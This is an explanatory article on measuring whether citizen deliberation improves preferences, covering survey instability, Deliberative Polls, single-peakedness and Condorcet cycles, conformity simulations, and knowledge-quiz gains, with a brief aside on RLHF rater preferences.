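# Measuring whether deliberation improves preferences

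## Why raw opinion is doubted and what is measured instead

In political science, deliberation means discussion that is substantive, balanced and civil. People discuss the options and the reasons for choosing among them, hear arguments from several sides, and treat one another with respect. Since the 1990s, researchers have brought together groups of ordinary citizens to deliberate on topics such as electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy. Such a group, with members chosen at least partly by lot, is called a mini-public.

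Many of these researchers hold that people's opinions are better after deliberation than before it, and that decision-makers should listen to the later ones. A questionnaire can't measure improvement directly, so researchers measure changes that they take as signs of it, called markers. They mainly use four: participants know more facts, their rankings of the options fit one shared dimension more closely, they agree more on what the issue is about, and their views contradict one another less.

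### Doubts about survey answers

The best-known evidence against raw opinion comes from *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse. It drew on a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered at random.

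The first and second interviews predicted answers in the third equally well. If people had been changing their minds, the second should have predicted them better, because less time had passed. The pattern instead fits a population in which some people hold fixed opinions and everyone else answers more or less at random. The fit was almost perfect on a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, though Converse had picked that question because it seemed the most likely to fit.

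People's answers on one issue were also a poor guide to their answers on others. Converse used the word "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the rest. Among candidates for Congress in 1958, the average association between answers on different domestic issues was 0.53, where 0 means no connection. Among the general public it was 0.23. Some opinions even seemed to conflict, since Americans who wanted more government welfare services also tended to insist on lower taxes.

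Small changes in wording also change answers, as several examples in *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, show. In January 2003, 68% of respondents favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question included the possibility that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. That drop is not obviously a fault in the respondents, since the longer question included a possible consequence that the shorter one left out. A difference found in 2005 is harder to excuse, because both questions described the same practice. When asked about letting doctors give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives, 51% were in favour, compared with 44% when asked about letting doctors assist such patients in committing suicide.

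Some people will give an opinion on a law that does not exist. The political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans about an invented "Public Affairs Act of 1975", and in one experiment 24% gave an opinion on it. Only 4% did when the interviewers also offered the answer "haven't thought much about this issue". HuffPost's *Beware* describes a 2013 repeat with the polling firm YouGov. Among respondents told that President Obama wanted to repeal the act, 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreed. Among those told that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed.

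Political scientists still argue about how much of this instability comes from the public and how much from the surveys. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, blame the surveys. They argue that any single question measures opinion with a lot of error, and that averaging many questions on the same broad issue reveals stable, well-structured preferences. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, agree that averaging helps, but argue that most people still lack stable views. In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, the correlation between a person's economic views at the start and at the end rose from 0.43 with one question to 0.61 with four. Even after averaging, the correlation was 0.88 among people who correctly identified which presidential candidate was further left on all four issues, but 0.36 among those who got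 all four wrong. Freeder and his co-authors conclude that only about 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

If Ansolabehere and colleagues are right, people already have preferences, and a pollster who wants to know them should ask more questions. If Converse is nearer the truth, a large part of the public has no settled preferences and would have to form them before even a careful poll could measure them. Later evidence favours Converse on many issues, but it does not support the extreme view that everyone outside a small core answers at random.

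### The Deliberative Poll

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, proposed the Deliberative Poll in 1988 as a way of letting people form that view. His diagnosis was "rational ignorance". One citizen's opinion has almost no effect on policy, so citizens have little reason to spend their evenings studying it. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* and the account by List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, describe the same sequence:

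1. Researchers interview a random sample of the population about the issue.
2. They invite the people in the sample to spend a weekend together, and send them briefing materials that set out the arguments for and against each option.
3. At the site, they assign participants at random to small groups. Trained moderators keep anyone from dominating and try to get everybody to speak. They do not steer the group towards an option, and they neither push for consensus nor discourage it.
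4. Each group works out questions, which participants then put to a panel of competing experts and politicians in a plenary session. Small groups and plenaries alternate through the weekend.
5. At the end, participants privately answer the same questions as at the beginning.

Some polls include a control group that answers the questions without attending. Fishkin and Luskin's *The Academic debate* describes a poll for the European Union that added a questionnaire on arrival. If the questions are the same, this can help separate what people picked up at home from what they picked up on site. Attendance has typically ranged from about 200 to 466 people. By Stanford's count, there have been more than 150 Deliberative Polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, and Fishkin has directed or advised all of them, so much of the evidence comes from people who built the method.

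Like a Deliberative Poll, a citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, gives them information and has them talk in small groups. But an assembly usually meets over several weekends and ends with joint recommendations, often after a vote. Citizens' juries and consensus conferences, with only a couple of dozen members, also aim at an agreed statement, as Fishkin and Jane Mansbridge note in their introduction to Dædalus' *The Prospects & Limits of Deliberative Democracy* (2017). A Deliberative Poll produces no joint text. Participants answer the same questions individually before and after deliberating, and so much of the work on markers uses this format because researchers can compare each person's two sets of answers.

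### Four markers

Suppose the residents of an apartment block have to do something about an old boiler, so they hold a meeting. They can repair it cheaply, buy a new gas boiler, or pay much more for a heat pump.

Researchers usually compute the knowledge marker as the share of factual questions that participants answer correctly. It rises when, for example, few residents know what a heat pump costs to run before a meeting and most know afterwards.

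The marker for rankings rises with the share of the group whose rankings fit one common line. The three options can be lined up by purchase price: repair, gas boiler, heat pump. A resident who prefers them in that order fits the line, as does one who prefers the reverse order or likes the gas boiler best. A resident who ranks the repair first, the heat pump second and the gas boiler last does not fit, because their liking falls and then rises along the line. That resident may still have a good reason, such as wanting either to spend next to nothing or to do the job properly. Rankings that fit are called "single-peaked", and voting theorists care about them because they make it less likely that majority votes will form a cycle in which every option loses to another.

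Agreement on what the issue is about can grow while disagreement about the answer stays where it was. At the start of the meeting one resident is thinking about money, another about noise and a third about the climate. By the end all of them see a choice between saving money and cutting emissions, and they still want different things. Christian List calls agreement on such a dimension meta-agreement. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer use the broader term meta-consensus, which also covers agreement on which values and beliefs are legitimate or relevant. (A related index, the Deliberative Reason Index, scores whether people who differ in their reasons differ about equally in their choices.)

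List and colleagues describe how discussion might lead people both to understand an issue in the same way and to rank the options along a shared line. In a discussion of energy, participants learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and natural gas is somewhere between, and they rank the three accordingly. But the paper also notes that people can reach such rankings by copying politicians they identify with, without understanding why the options line up that way.

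The consistency marker measures how well one person's views fit together without contradiction. Suppose a resident arrives wanting lower monthly charges, more spending on the building and a bigger reserve fund. If the meeting leads the resident to give up one of the three, the marker rises. This marker closely resembles Converse's constraint, which he illustrated with a similar example. He noted that nobody can coherently want government to spend more, tax less and improve its budget balance all at once.

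All four are outcome markers, because they describe what people know or think after the talking is over. Other research scores the talk itself, and its leading tool is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger and two colleagues published in 2003. Coders read a transcript and rate contributions on criteria such as whether speakers justify their positions and show respect for others. In *How Deliberation Happens* (2023), Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, including Bächtiger, object that a high score does not show whether participants weighed the relevant considerations, and that the index mostly adds up qualities of individuals, although deliberation is something a group does. The objection is fair, since the residents might hold a courteous, well-argued meeting and leave with every opinion unchanged. But outcome markers can also mislead. If the residents fell into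 line behind the loudest neighbour, they might leave with well-ordered rankings, and an outcome marker alone would miss what went wrong in the meeting.

### From a marker to better preferences

The argument based on these markers is that deliberation raises a marker, a higher marker shows that preferences have improved, and decision-makers should therefore use the preferences people hold afterwards. If the argument works, it justifies treating those later preferences as the better guide without anyone having to judge separately whether they are right, which is a large part of its appeal. Niemeyer and colleagues say that a good measure should involve no outside value judgment about the substance of what a group concludes. However, the argument contains three questions, and answering one leaves the others open.

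One doubt is whether the score tracks what it stands for. List and colleagues want to know how far participants have learned the arguments on each side and the circumstances of other people, but they can count only correct answers to factual questions. For one of the Texas electricity polls, the whole index consists of five such questions. The markers also come from surveys, so the usual doubt about survey answers applies to them too. If participants fill in the final questionnaire more carefully than the first, their answers may become more consistent even if their views have not changed.

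Measuring a change does not show that deliberation caused it. A Deliberative Poll combines reading, expert panels, group discussion, and conversation over meals, and in the weeks beforehand, people who know they will attend may start to follow the news. Any of these could cause the change, as could the questionnaire itself. Converse describes an experiment in which William McGuire scattered logically related statements through a long questionnaire for students without pointing out the connections. When the students answered it again a week later, their answers were measurably less inconsistent, although the experiment had included no discussion. Researchers therefore need a comparison group before they can attribute a before-and-after rise in consistency to discussion.

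The hardest question is whether the change is an improvement. Stanford describes the new opinions in a Deliberative Poll as representing "the conclusions the public would reach" with more information and engagement. Someone could accept that prediction and still ask why those conclusions deserve more weight. Greater coherence would not settle the question, because a loyal party member could score very well on consistency without having thought much about any of the issues. Converse thought that the orderly opinions of political elites owed less to logic than to learning beliefs from society in ready-made packages. Freeder and colleagues found stable views mainly among people who both knew their party's positions and agreed with them.

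In a 2007 Deliberative Poll in Sofia, whose results Stanford University lists among its selected cases, agreement that the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%. Agreement that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone" rose from 60% to 69%. Many people would welcome the fall and be troubled by the rise, but a marker that certified the group's later opinions as a whole would certify both.

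Developers of AI systems now face a version of this choice, since they can use people's opinions as they find them or put people through some process first. They train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards what they prefer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies Converse's doubts to these ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, although the paper accepts that many ratings, especially where one answer is clearly better, do reflect stable preferences. Developers also consult the public directly. OpenAI, for example, collected views from over 1,000 people worldwide and used them to update its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models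 should behave. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences in new contexts form through reflection, and proposes that a language model guide users through it. But whoever designs such a process influences the preferences it produces, and a developer who favours these over the raw ones needs some reason to think they are better.

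## What voting theory and simulations say about single-peaked preferences

Voting theorists studied single-peaked rankings decades before anyone tried to produce them through discussion. They wanted to know when majority voting gives a group a definite answer. The Marquis de Condorcet had found in the eighteenth century that it sometimes doesn't, even if every voter knows what they want.

### A majority that contradicts itself

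Suppose nine people have to choose how their town will generate electricity. Three rank coal first, gas second and wind last (C-G-W), three rank the options G-W-C, and three rank them W-C-G.

The town compares the options two at a time. Coal beats gas by six votes to three, because the C-G-W and W-C-G voters prefer it. Gas beats wind by six to three, but wind also beats coal by six to three, which creates a majority cycle. Whichever option the town builds, two thirds of the voters would prefer the same alternative.

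A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the chair puts coal against gas first and then the winner against wind, wind wins. Starting with gas against wind leads to coal, and starting with wind against coal leads to gas. A cycle can also reward insincere voting. When the chair starts with coal against gas, sincere voting leads to wind, which the C-G-W voters like least. If they vote for gas in the first round instead, gas wins that round and then beats wind, giving them their second choice.

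Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem extends beyond pairwise votes. No method that accepts every possible set of rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking and also meet a few modest conditions, such as not letting one person dictate the result. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that such problems make democracy less meaningful. Other scholars reply that cycles are rare in practice. List and colleagues think this may well be true, and they suspect that deliberation is part of the reason.

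Suppose the three W-C-G voters change to W-G-C, still ranking wind first but moving gas up to second. Gas now beats both coal and wind by six to three, which makes it a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head to head. Wind still beats coal, so the majority's full ranking is G-W-C, and the order of the votes no longer matters. First choices are still split three, three and three.

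### Why a shared line prevents cycles

After the switch, all nine rankings fit the line coal, gas, wind. A ranking of three options fits a line unless it puts the middle option last, and nobody now puts gas last. The full set of rankings, which voting theorists call a profile, is therefore single-peaked, and the line is its structuring dimension. The line shows the order of the options but not the distances between them, so someone who likes gas best may put either coal or wind second.

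Duncan Black proved in 1948 that a single-peaked profile with an odd number of voters always has a Condorcet winner. List (2002) explains the idea behind the result in *Two Concepts of Agreement*. In a group of nine people with single-peaked preferences, each person can be placed in a line by their favourite option, with coal supporters on the left, gas supporters next and wind supporters on the right. In this example the fifth person, who is in the middle of the line, favours gas. In a vote between gas and coal, the fifth person chooses gas. So does everyone further right, because gas is either their favourite or lies between coal and their favourite. Gas therefore gets at least five of the nine votes. It beats wind for the same reason, with the votes of the fifth person and everyone further left. However many options there are, the middle person's favourite wins every pairwise vote.

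The same reasoning rules out cycles lower down the group's ranking. If the town drops options from the list, the remaining rankings still fit the line, so any three options have a winner among themselves and cannot form a cycle. Longer cycles cannot occur either, because each would contain a cycle of three.

Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that single-peaked preferences also make it possible to hold a vote in which nobody gains by lying. The town could ask all nine people for their favourite and build the middle one. A coal supporter who falsely names gas changes nothing, and one who falsely names wind can only push the result further from coal. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that without some restriction on people's rankings, voters can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that always picks a single winner from three or more options, unless the rule lets one voter dictate the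 result or prevents some option from ever winning.

### How to read the score

The rankings in a large group rarely all fit one line, so researchers measure how close they come. List and colleagues use a score called proximity to single-peakedness, S = m/n, where n is the number of people in the group and m is the largest number whose rankings all fit the same line. In the town's cycle, every possible line leaves out the three people who rank its middle option last, so S is 6/9, or 0.67. After the wind supporters switch, S is 1.

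Other changes of mind would have raised the score just as much. In every row of the table after the first, three people swap their second and third choices and nobody else changes their ranking.

| Who changes | Their new ranking | S | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 6/9 | None |
| Wind supporters | W-G-C | 9/9 | Gas |
| Gas supporters | G-C-W | 9/9 | Coal |
| Coal supporters | C-W-G | 9/9 | Wind |

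Any of the three options can win with a perfect score, depending on who moves, so the score doesn't show which option is right. A perfect score also doesn't require the line to have a meaning. When the gas supporters move, the line runs gas, coal, wind, and it is hard to say what that would measure.

A score of 0.67 is the lowest that three options allow, although it may sound like a fair amount of structure. The reason starts with a count of the rankings without ties that fit a given line of k options. Each ranking can be built from the bottom up. The least-liked option must sit at one of the two ends of the line, because otherwise the person's liking would fall towards it and then rise again. Once that option is removed, the next-worst must sit at one of the two ends of what remains. After k − 1 such choices only the favourite is left, so 2^(k−1) of the k! possible rankings fit the line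 (k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1).

By symmetry, each ranking fits 2^(k−1) of the k! possible lines. The share of a group that fits a line, averaged over all the lines, is therefore exactly 2^(k−1)/k!, whatever the group's rankings are. The best line fits at least the average share, so S cannot fall below this number.

| Options | Rankings that fit a line | Lowest possible S | Position of S = 0.70 between the lowest value and 1 |
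|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 6 | 2/3 | 10% of the way up |
| 4 | 8 of 24 | 1/3 | 55% of the way up |
| 5 | 16 of 120 | 2/15 | 65% of the way up |

A score of 0.70 thus indicates almost no alignment when a question has three options, but a good deal when it has five. Small groups also tend to score higher by chance, because researchers pick the line after seeing the rankings. Nine people who ranked three options at random would average about 0.82, and 300 people would average just under 0.70. The effect is slight for a whole Deliberative Poll, but it could mislead anyone comparing a small subgroup with a large one.

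A high score makes a cycle unlikely but still possible. Suppose that of 101 voters, 50 rank the options coal-gas-wind, 50 rank them gas-wind-coal and one ranks them wind-coal-gas. All but one fit the line coal, gas, wind, so S is 0.99. Yet coal beats gas by 51 to 50, gas beats wind by 100 to 1, and wind beats coal by 51 to 50. Such a close balance would be very rare. List and colleagues generated a million random profiles over three options and found that, in groups of 101, a Condorcet winner became more likely as S rose. List also cites earlier work in which a consistent group ranking was likely when only 75% of people, or even fewer, fit a common line.

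### The route from shared understanding to a shared line

David Miller suggested in 1992 that discussion could bring people's rankings into this kind of order. List, and then John Dryzek and List together, turned the suggestion into a hypothesis with three steps:

1. Deliberation leads people to see the issue in terms of one shared dimension, such as the trade-off between low cost and clean air.
2. It leads them to agree on where each option lies on that dimension.
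3. It leads each person to pick a favourite position and to like options less the further they lie from it.

List describes the three steps, in deliberately simplified terms, as questions of values, fact and rationality. Discussion is supposed to help because people have to defend their preferences to others with reasons that those others can recognise. Together, the three steps would produce meta-agreement, and a single-peaked profile would follow.

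In the town, the hypothesis has to explain why the W-C-G voters would move gas to second place. Those three people could have reached the same ranking for different reasons. One may worry about imported fuel, because the town has its own coal and wind but would have to buy gas from abroad. Another may want clean air above all and believe that leaking methane makes gas worse than coal. The third may accept that gas is more expensive than coal and dirtier than wind, and rank it last for both reasons. To change all three rankings, the discussion would have to change what the first person values, what the second believes, and how the third weighs the options.

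### How much the three steps demand

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that these steps require far more than they seem to. They reject both of the advantages that supporters of the hypothesis claim for meta-agreement, namely that it is easier to reach than substantive agreement (agreement on which option is best) and more respectful of people's differences.

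They begin with the shared dimension. If the nine voters agreed only that the choice was about clean air, and agreed how clean each option was, they would all rank the options W-G-C. Disagreement can remain only if people agree on two values and also accept that the two are exact opposites, so that the order from cheapest to most expensive is the order from dirtiest to cleanest. If wind became cheaper than gas, the two orders would no longer match, and people who had agreed to talk about cost and clean air might not be ordering the options along the same dimension.

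To place the options the same way, people must also all mean the same thing by the words they use and expect the same results from each policy. Ottonelli and Porello point out that much political argument is about these matters. For example, people who all want gender equality disagree about whether different retirement ages for men and women promote it or violate it. If they all have to adopt one meaning of the term before their rankings can be single-peaked, the process removes a disagreement that matters to them.

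Fully agreeing on a ranking can be less demanding than reaching a common understanding of the issue. In many countries, feminists and liberals of different strands have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while holding very different ideas of what an equal society would look like.

Some sensible preferences have two peaks. This is a problem for the last step, which looks safest because it seems to require only that people follow their own stated concerns. The economist Jonathan Aldred gave the example of someone who prefers both very long and very short hair to medium-length hair. Ottonelli and Porello answer that this person is judging by something other than length, perhaps by how young or "cool" a haircut looks. Roy and Abou Zeid (2023) disagree in *Meta-agreement and Rational Single-Peaked Preferences*, arguing that two good things may be worth less together than separately,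 as pickles and jam on the same slice of toast are for most people, and that this involves no irrationality.

The energy example supports them. Suppose everyone scores coal 10 for cheapness and 0 for cleanness, wind 0 and 10, and gas 3 and 3. Both values put the options in the expected order, with gas in the middle. But anyone who weights the two values equally gets totals of 10 for coal, 10 for wind and 6 for gas, and so ranks gas last. This person has completed the first two steps without making a mistake or adding a third concern, yet their ranking is still not single-peaked.

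Ottonelli and Porello note that until people rank the options, an observer knows only that they are using the same words. If someone's ranking then doesn't fit the group's understanding of the issue, the observer cannot tell whether that person is being irrational or never shared that understanding.

### What defenders can answer

List anticipated part of this criticism. He says agreement on a dimension is in many cases "much more demanding" than agreement on facts. He also quotes the economist Dennis Mueller, who thought single-peakedness was a fairly mild assumption for issues with one dimension but found it implausible that issues have only one. List accepts that some decisions may have so many sides that people agree on neither the answer nor how to look at the problem.

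The town's choice could easily be such a case. Suppose that after a thorough discussion everyone agrees that cost, clean air and reliance on imports all matter, and how each option performs on all three. The people most worried about imports can still rank the options W-C-G, those who care most about cost can rank them C-G-W, and those who want a moderately clean fuel at a moderate price can put gas first and coal last. The original cycle then returns, so a group can come to understand an issue better without scoring any higher on S.

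A better reply is that deliberation does not have to succeed completely. Ottonelli and Porello describe what a whole group would need to reach single-peakedness through meta-agreement, whereas List and colleagues claim only that deliberation tends to raise S. List and colleagues also do not require a particularly natural dimension. It is enough that some reasons become prominent for enough people, even if those people are not conscious of the process. Since a modest rise in S already makes cycles less likely, the case for deliberation as a protection against cycles survives the criticism. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that a shared dimension can remain "provisional and contestable". Ottonelli and Porello reply that respecting pluralism means letting several views of an issue exist side by side, which a shared view does not do even if it may change later.

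If partial agreement is enough, as this defence holds, a rise in S is weak evidence that people have come to understand the issue in the same way, since they may only be copying politicians. To separate the two explanations, List and colleagues predict that S should rise most among people who learn most, and rise little on issues the public has already discussed. They test these predictions with before-and-after rankings on thirteen issues.

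### Simulated groups without shared reasons

Computer models show how close rankings can come to being single-peaked when people exchange no reasons. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated people who only announce their rankings and adjust them to one another's. *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, a later paper by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, describes the set-up.

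The simulated people rank three options and may declare ties, which gives 13 possible rankings. Each person starts with one of these at random. They then speak in turn, and after every announcement each listener moves to the ranking that minimises

√(b × d(own, new)² + (1 − b) × d(announced, new)²),

where d is the distance between two rankings and b is the weight that listeners give to their own view. One way to measure distance is to count the pairs of options that two rankings put in a different order. In the 2021 model b is at least one half, so nobody trusts a speaker more than themselves. After about three rounds the movement usually stops.

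A simulated W-C-G voter hears someone announce G-W-C. The two rankings disagree about two pairs, and W-G-C lies halfway between them, so a listener who weighs both views equally moves to W-G-C. This same switch ended the town's cycle, but the simulation involves no reasoning about cost, clean air or anything else.

Because the model allows ties, Rafiee Rad and Roy measure how close the group's preferences are to being single-plateaued, a looser version of single-peaked in which the peak can be flat. Someone may, for example, like gas and wind equally and coal less. They argue that when people can express indifference, single-plateaued preferences ensure a coherent group ranking, while single-peaked preferences do not. They also argue that the case for meta-agreement does not apply to this looser condition, but in their simulations deliberation still tended to bring groups closer to it.

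However, when people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences rather than remove them. Sahrani's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, reproduced this pattern in simulations with 51 voters, three options and no ties. The simulations ended without cycles when the bias, b, was below 0.73. When b was between about 0.73 and 0.85, some groups that had started without a cycle acquired one if the distance between two rankings was measured by the number of pairs they ordered differently.

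Under this formula, stubbornness can lead to a cycle. Someone who gives their own view slightly more than three quarters of the weight ignores a speaker who disagrees about two pairs, but still takes one step towards a speaker who disagrees about all three. People therefore keep moving until no two of them hold opposite rankings. No two of C-G-W, G-W-C and W-C-G are opposites, so a group can settle on these three rankings, and if similar numbers of people hold each one, the result is the town's cycle. If everyone gives their own view more than five sixths of the weight, nobody moves.

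In this model, coherence depends on people's willingness to give way, since the simulated people have no understanding of the issue to share. Real groups may work differently. The simulated groups usually end in or near consensus, whereas List and colleagues report that substantive agreement does not generally increase in Deliberative Polls. But the model does show that S can rise without meta-agreement, and the way it rises is not always reassuring. Rafiee Rad and colleagues found that whoever spoke first had a large influence on the outcome. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was the closest to the group's final ranking, or tied for closest, in 35 to 37% of runs, compared with about 8% for people who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight with others. Groups that followed their first speaker more closely also tended to show larger gains in single-plateauedness.

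Participants could exploit such a process. Sahrani gives an example that works equally well with energy. One person wants C-G-W and never changes position, while everyone else holds G-C-W and is willing to meet any speaker halfway. If the stubborn person announces C-G-W, the others have no strict ranking in between to move to. If that person pretends to want C-W-G, the halfway point is C-G-W, and the others all move there. Moulin's theorem can protect the vote at the end of a meeting from this sort of tactic, but not the discussion beforehand.

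Sahrani also built a model that does include a form of meta-agreement. Its simulated voters hold opinions on policies and beliefs about where each candidate stands, and they move both towards the views of people they trust. This model also produced fewer cycles and higher scores on S. But when Sahrani compared it with data from a real deliberation, it predicted each person's final views less accurately than their original views did. Since S rises both in a model with shared beliefs about the options and in one without them, a rise in a real group could occur with or without such beliefs.

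In *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model*, Columbu, De Martino and Giansanti (2007) simulated people who changed their preferences only by conforming to others. They gave 1,001 simulated people random rankings of five options. Each person then adopted the majority ranking of everyone whose ranking was sufficiently similar to their own, unless that majority ranking contained a cycle. Without any interaction, the whole group's majority ranking was free of cycles with a probability of about 0.54. The probability rose to 0.9 when rankings counted as similar even if they disagreed on up to 80% of the pairs of options.

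The benefit disappeared when everyone listened to everyone, because either the whole group already had a consistent majority ranking, which everyone copied, or it had a cycle and nobody changed their ranking. Conformity made no difference with four options, and the improvement was even larger with more than five. But in those larger problems, only about a tenth of the possible rankings remained at the setting that worked best, which Columbu and colleagues call herding.

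Nobody in that model learns a fact or hears an argument, yet the group becomes much better at reaching a consistent decision. Black's theorem applies equally to this group and to one whose members have carefully weighed cost against clean air, because the proof uses only people's rankings, not how they arrived at them. A higher S is a good reason to expect a coherent majority choice, but researchers need separate evidence about what raised it before they can treat it as a sign of better preferences.

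## Knowledge gains in before-and-after surveys

Learning is one possible sign that deliberation has improved people's preferences. If people rank the options in a more orderly way because they now know more about them, they should also do better on a quiz. Researchers therefore ask the same few factual questions in the first and last questionnaires. Each person's score is the share of questions they answer correctly, with "don't know" usually counted as a wrong answer. The knowledge gain is the average score afterwards minus the average score before.

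### How much participants learn

List and colleagues had enough factual questions to do this for ten of their thirteen issues. Each of three Texas electricity polls used a single quiz for two issues, so there are seven indices. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by the largest possible gain, which is 1 minus the initial score.

| Poll | Questions | Before | After | Gain | Share of possible gain |
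|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Power and Light (electricity) | 5 | 0.360 | 0.580 | 0.219 | 34% |
| West Texas Utilities (electricity) | 5 | 0.399 | 0.687 | 0.288 | 48% |
| Southwestern Electric Power (electricity) | 5 | 0.435 | 0.638 | 0.203 | 36% |
| New Haven, sharing of tax revenue | 6 | 0.362 | 0.607 | 0.245 | 38% |
| New Haven, airport | 6 | 0.407 | 0.588 | 0.182 | 31% |
| Australia, head of state | 12 | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.243 | 51% |
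| Britain, future of the monarchy | 9 | 0.646 | 0.794 | 0.148 | 42% |

The average gain is 0.218, or about 22 points on a 100-point test. That is a lot for one weekend and the weeks before it, but it is measured with only a few questions. The West Texas participants, who gained the most, got about one and a half more questions right out of five. In each New Haven index, four of the six questions are about New Haven in general and only two are about the issue under discussion.

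List and colleagues point out that participants gained less knowledge on the three issues that had already received a lot of public attention (the airport, the Australian head of state and the monarchy) than on revenue sharing, which had received little. The average gains were 0.191 and 0.245. But participants knew more about the three well-known issues to begin with, so they had less room to improve. They made about 41% of the possible gain on those issues, on average, and 38% on revenue sharing, so the shortfall disappears when gains are measured this way.

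The quiz questions are easier to judge in the first Deliberative Poll, which was held in Manchester in April 1994 and was about crime. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) reports that researchers interviewed 869 people across Britain, 301 of whom came for the weekend. The quiz had eight true-or-false statements.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Answer | Correct before | Correct after |
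|---|---|---|---|
| British courts can sentence a murderer to death | False | 85.0% | 79.7% |
| Britain has the largest prison population in Western Europe | True | 49.7% | 80.0% |
| Britain has more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined | True | 20.3% | 58.0% |
| A local magistrates' court can hold a jury trial | False | 58.3% | 68.0% |
| Parliament has about 100 members | False | 69.0% | 67.0% |
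| The longest time allowed between general elections is four years | False | 27.3% | 24.7% |
| Britain elects its parliament by proportional representation | False | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Nobody can be on the electoral register in two places | False | 18.3% | 14.0% |

Luskin and his co-authors dropped the last statement because it amounted to a trick question. People can register in two places, but they can't vote in both at the same election. On the other seven statements, the average score rose by 9.7 points. It would have risen by 7.9 points with the trick question included, and it rose by 18.1 on the four questions about the legal system alone, so the measured gain depends on which questions are counted.

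A Danish poll in August 2000 brought together 364 people to discuss the coming referendum on adopting the euro. Researchers questioned them before, during and after the event (Andersen and Hansen, 2002, *Deliberativt demokrati og den nationale folkehøring om euroen*). *How deliberation makes better citizens* (Hansen and Normann Andersen, 2007) treats the poll as a quasi-experiment, meaning that it lacked the full controls of a true experiment. It reports that opinions changed considerably, knowledge rose, and participants became better at forming reasoned opinions. It also reports self-interest and domination in the discussions. A knowledge quiz cannot detect domination, because people can learn facts from someone who hardly lets them speak.

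### What can distort the score

Lucky guesses make people look better informed than they are, and they do so more at the start than at the end. Suppose 100 residents of the apartment block answer a true-or-false question about heat pumps:

| | Know the answer | Guess | Say "don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| After the meeting | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 10 |

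Half of the guesses are right each time. Forty residents have learned the answer, but the number of correct answers has risen by only 30, because ten fewer people guessed luckily the second time. The usual correction subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones, on the reasoning that a true-or-false question should produce about as many unlucky guesses as lucky ones. That gives 40 − 20 = 20 before and 70 − 10 = 60 after, which recovers the true gain of 40. (With k possible answers, one subtracts the number wrong divided by k − 1.)

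The correction underestimates knowledge when people are misinformed. If the 20 residents who were wrong at first had all believed the same misleading article and nobody had guessed, all 40 correct answers would reflect real knowledge, but the formula would count only 20 of them. Something similar may have happened in Manchester, where only 20.3% of participants were right about life sentences beforehand. If everyone had guessed at random, about 50% would have been right, so most participants must have either said they didn't know or believed the opposite.

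When Luskin and colleagues tried this correction, it made very little difference to their analysis. In *Guessing and Forgetting*, Cor and Sood (2016) developed a more elaborate correction, which assumes that people do not lose knowledge over a short period. Applied to Deliberative Polls, it raises estimates of learning by about 13%, so a gain of 20 points would become nearly 23. It also removes the gap between men and women in how much they learned, and halves the gap in what they knew beforehand. Cor and Sood note in their supporting information that guessing is a bigger threat when a quiz offers no "don't know" option.

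Asking the same questions twice can also raise scores, since people may look up answers they didn't know in the first interview. The Manchester results are some evidence against this explanation, because people who had become better at quizzes in general should also have improved on the political questions, and they didn't. Europolis, a 2009 poll across the European Union, provides better evidence. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders 2012) compared 348 participants with a control group of 729 people who answered questionnaires in April and August but did not attend. Knowledge rose significantly among the participants and hardly changed in the control group. However, the participants answered the quiz four times and the control group only twice, so the comparison does not fully remove the effect of repetition.

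The gain also means less if the questions come straight from the briefing booklet. If the running cost of a heat pump is in both the booklet and the quiz, a correct answer shows that residents read the booklet and remembered the figure for a few days, but not that they could work out what would happen if electricity prices doubled. A harder test would include questions on the same subject whose answers are not in the booklet.

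A quiz can miss learning among the people who learn most, because someone who gets all seven questions right at the start cannot score any higher after the weekend. Luskin, Helfer and Sood (2016), in *Measuring Learning in Informative Processes*, think this ceiling is a serious problem because survey questions are so easy compared with everything there is to know. They estimate that even the best-informed person knows less than a thousandth of the relevant facts about politics, yet would get full marks on an ordinary quiz. In their model, people with moderate knowledge show the largest measured gains, while those who start out knowing the most learn the most but show no gain.

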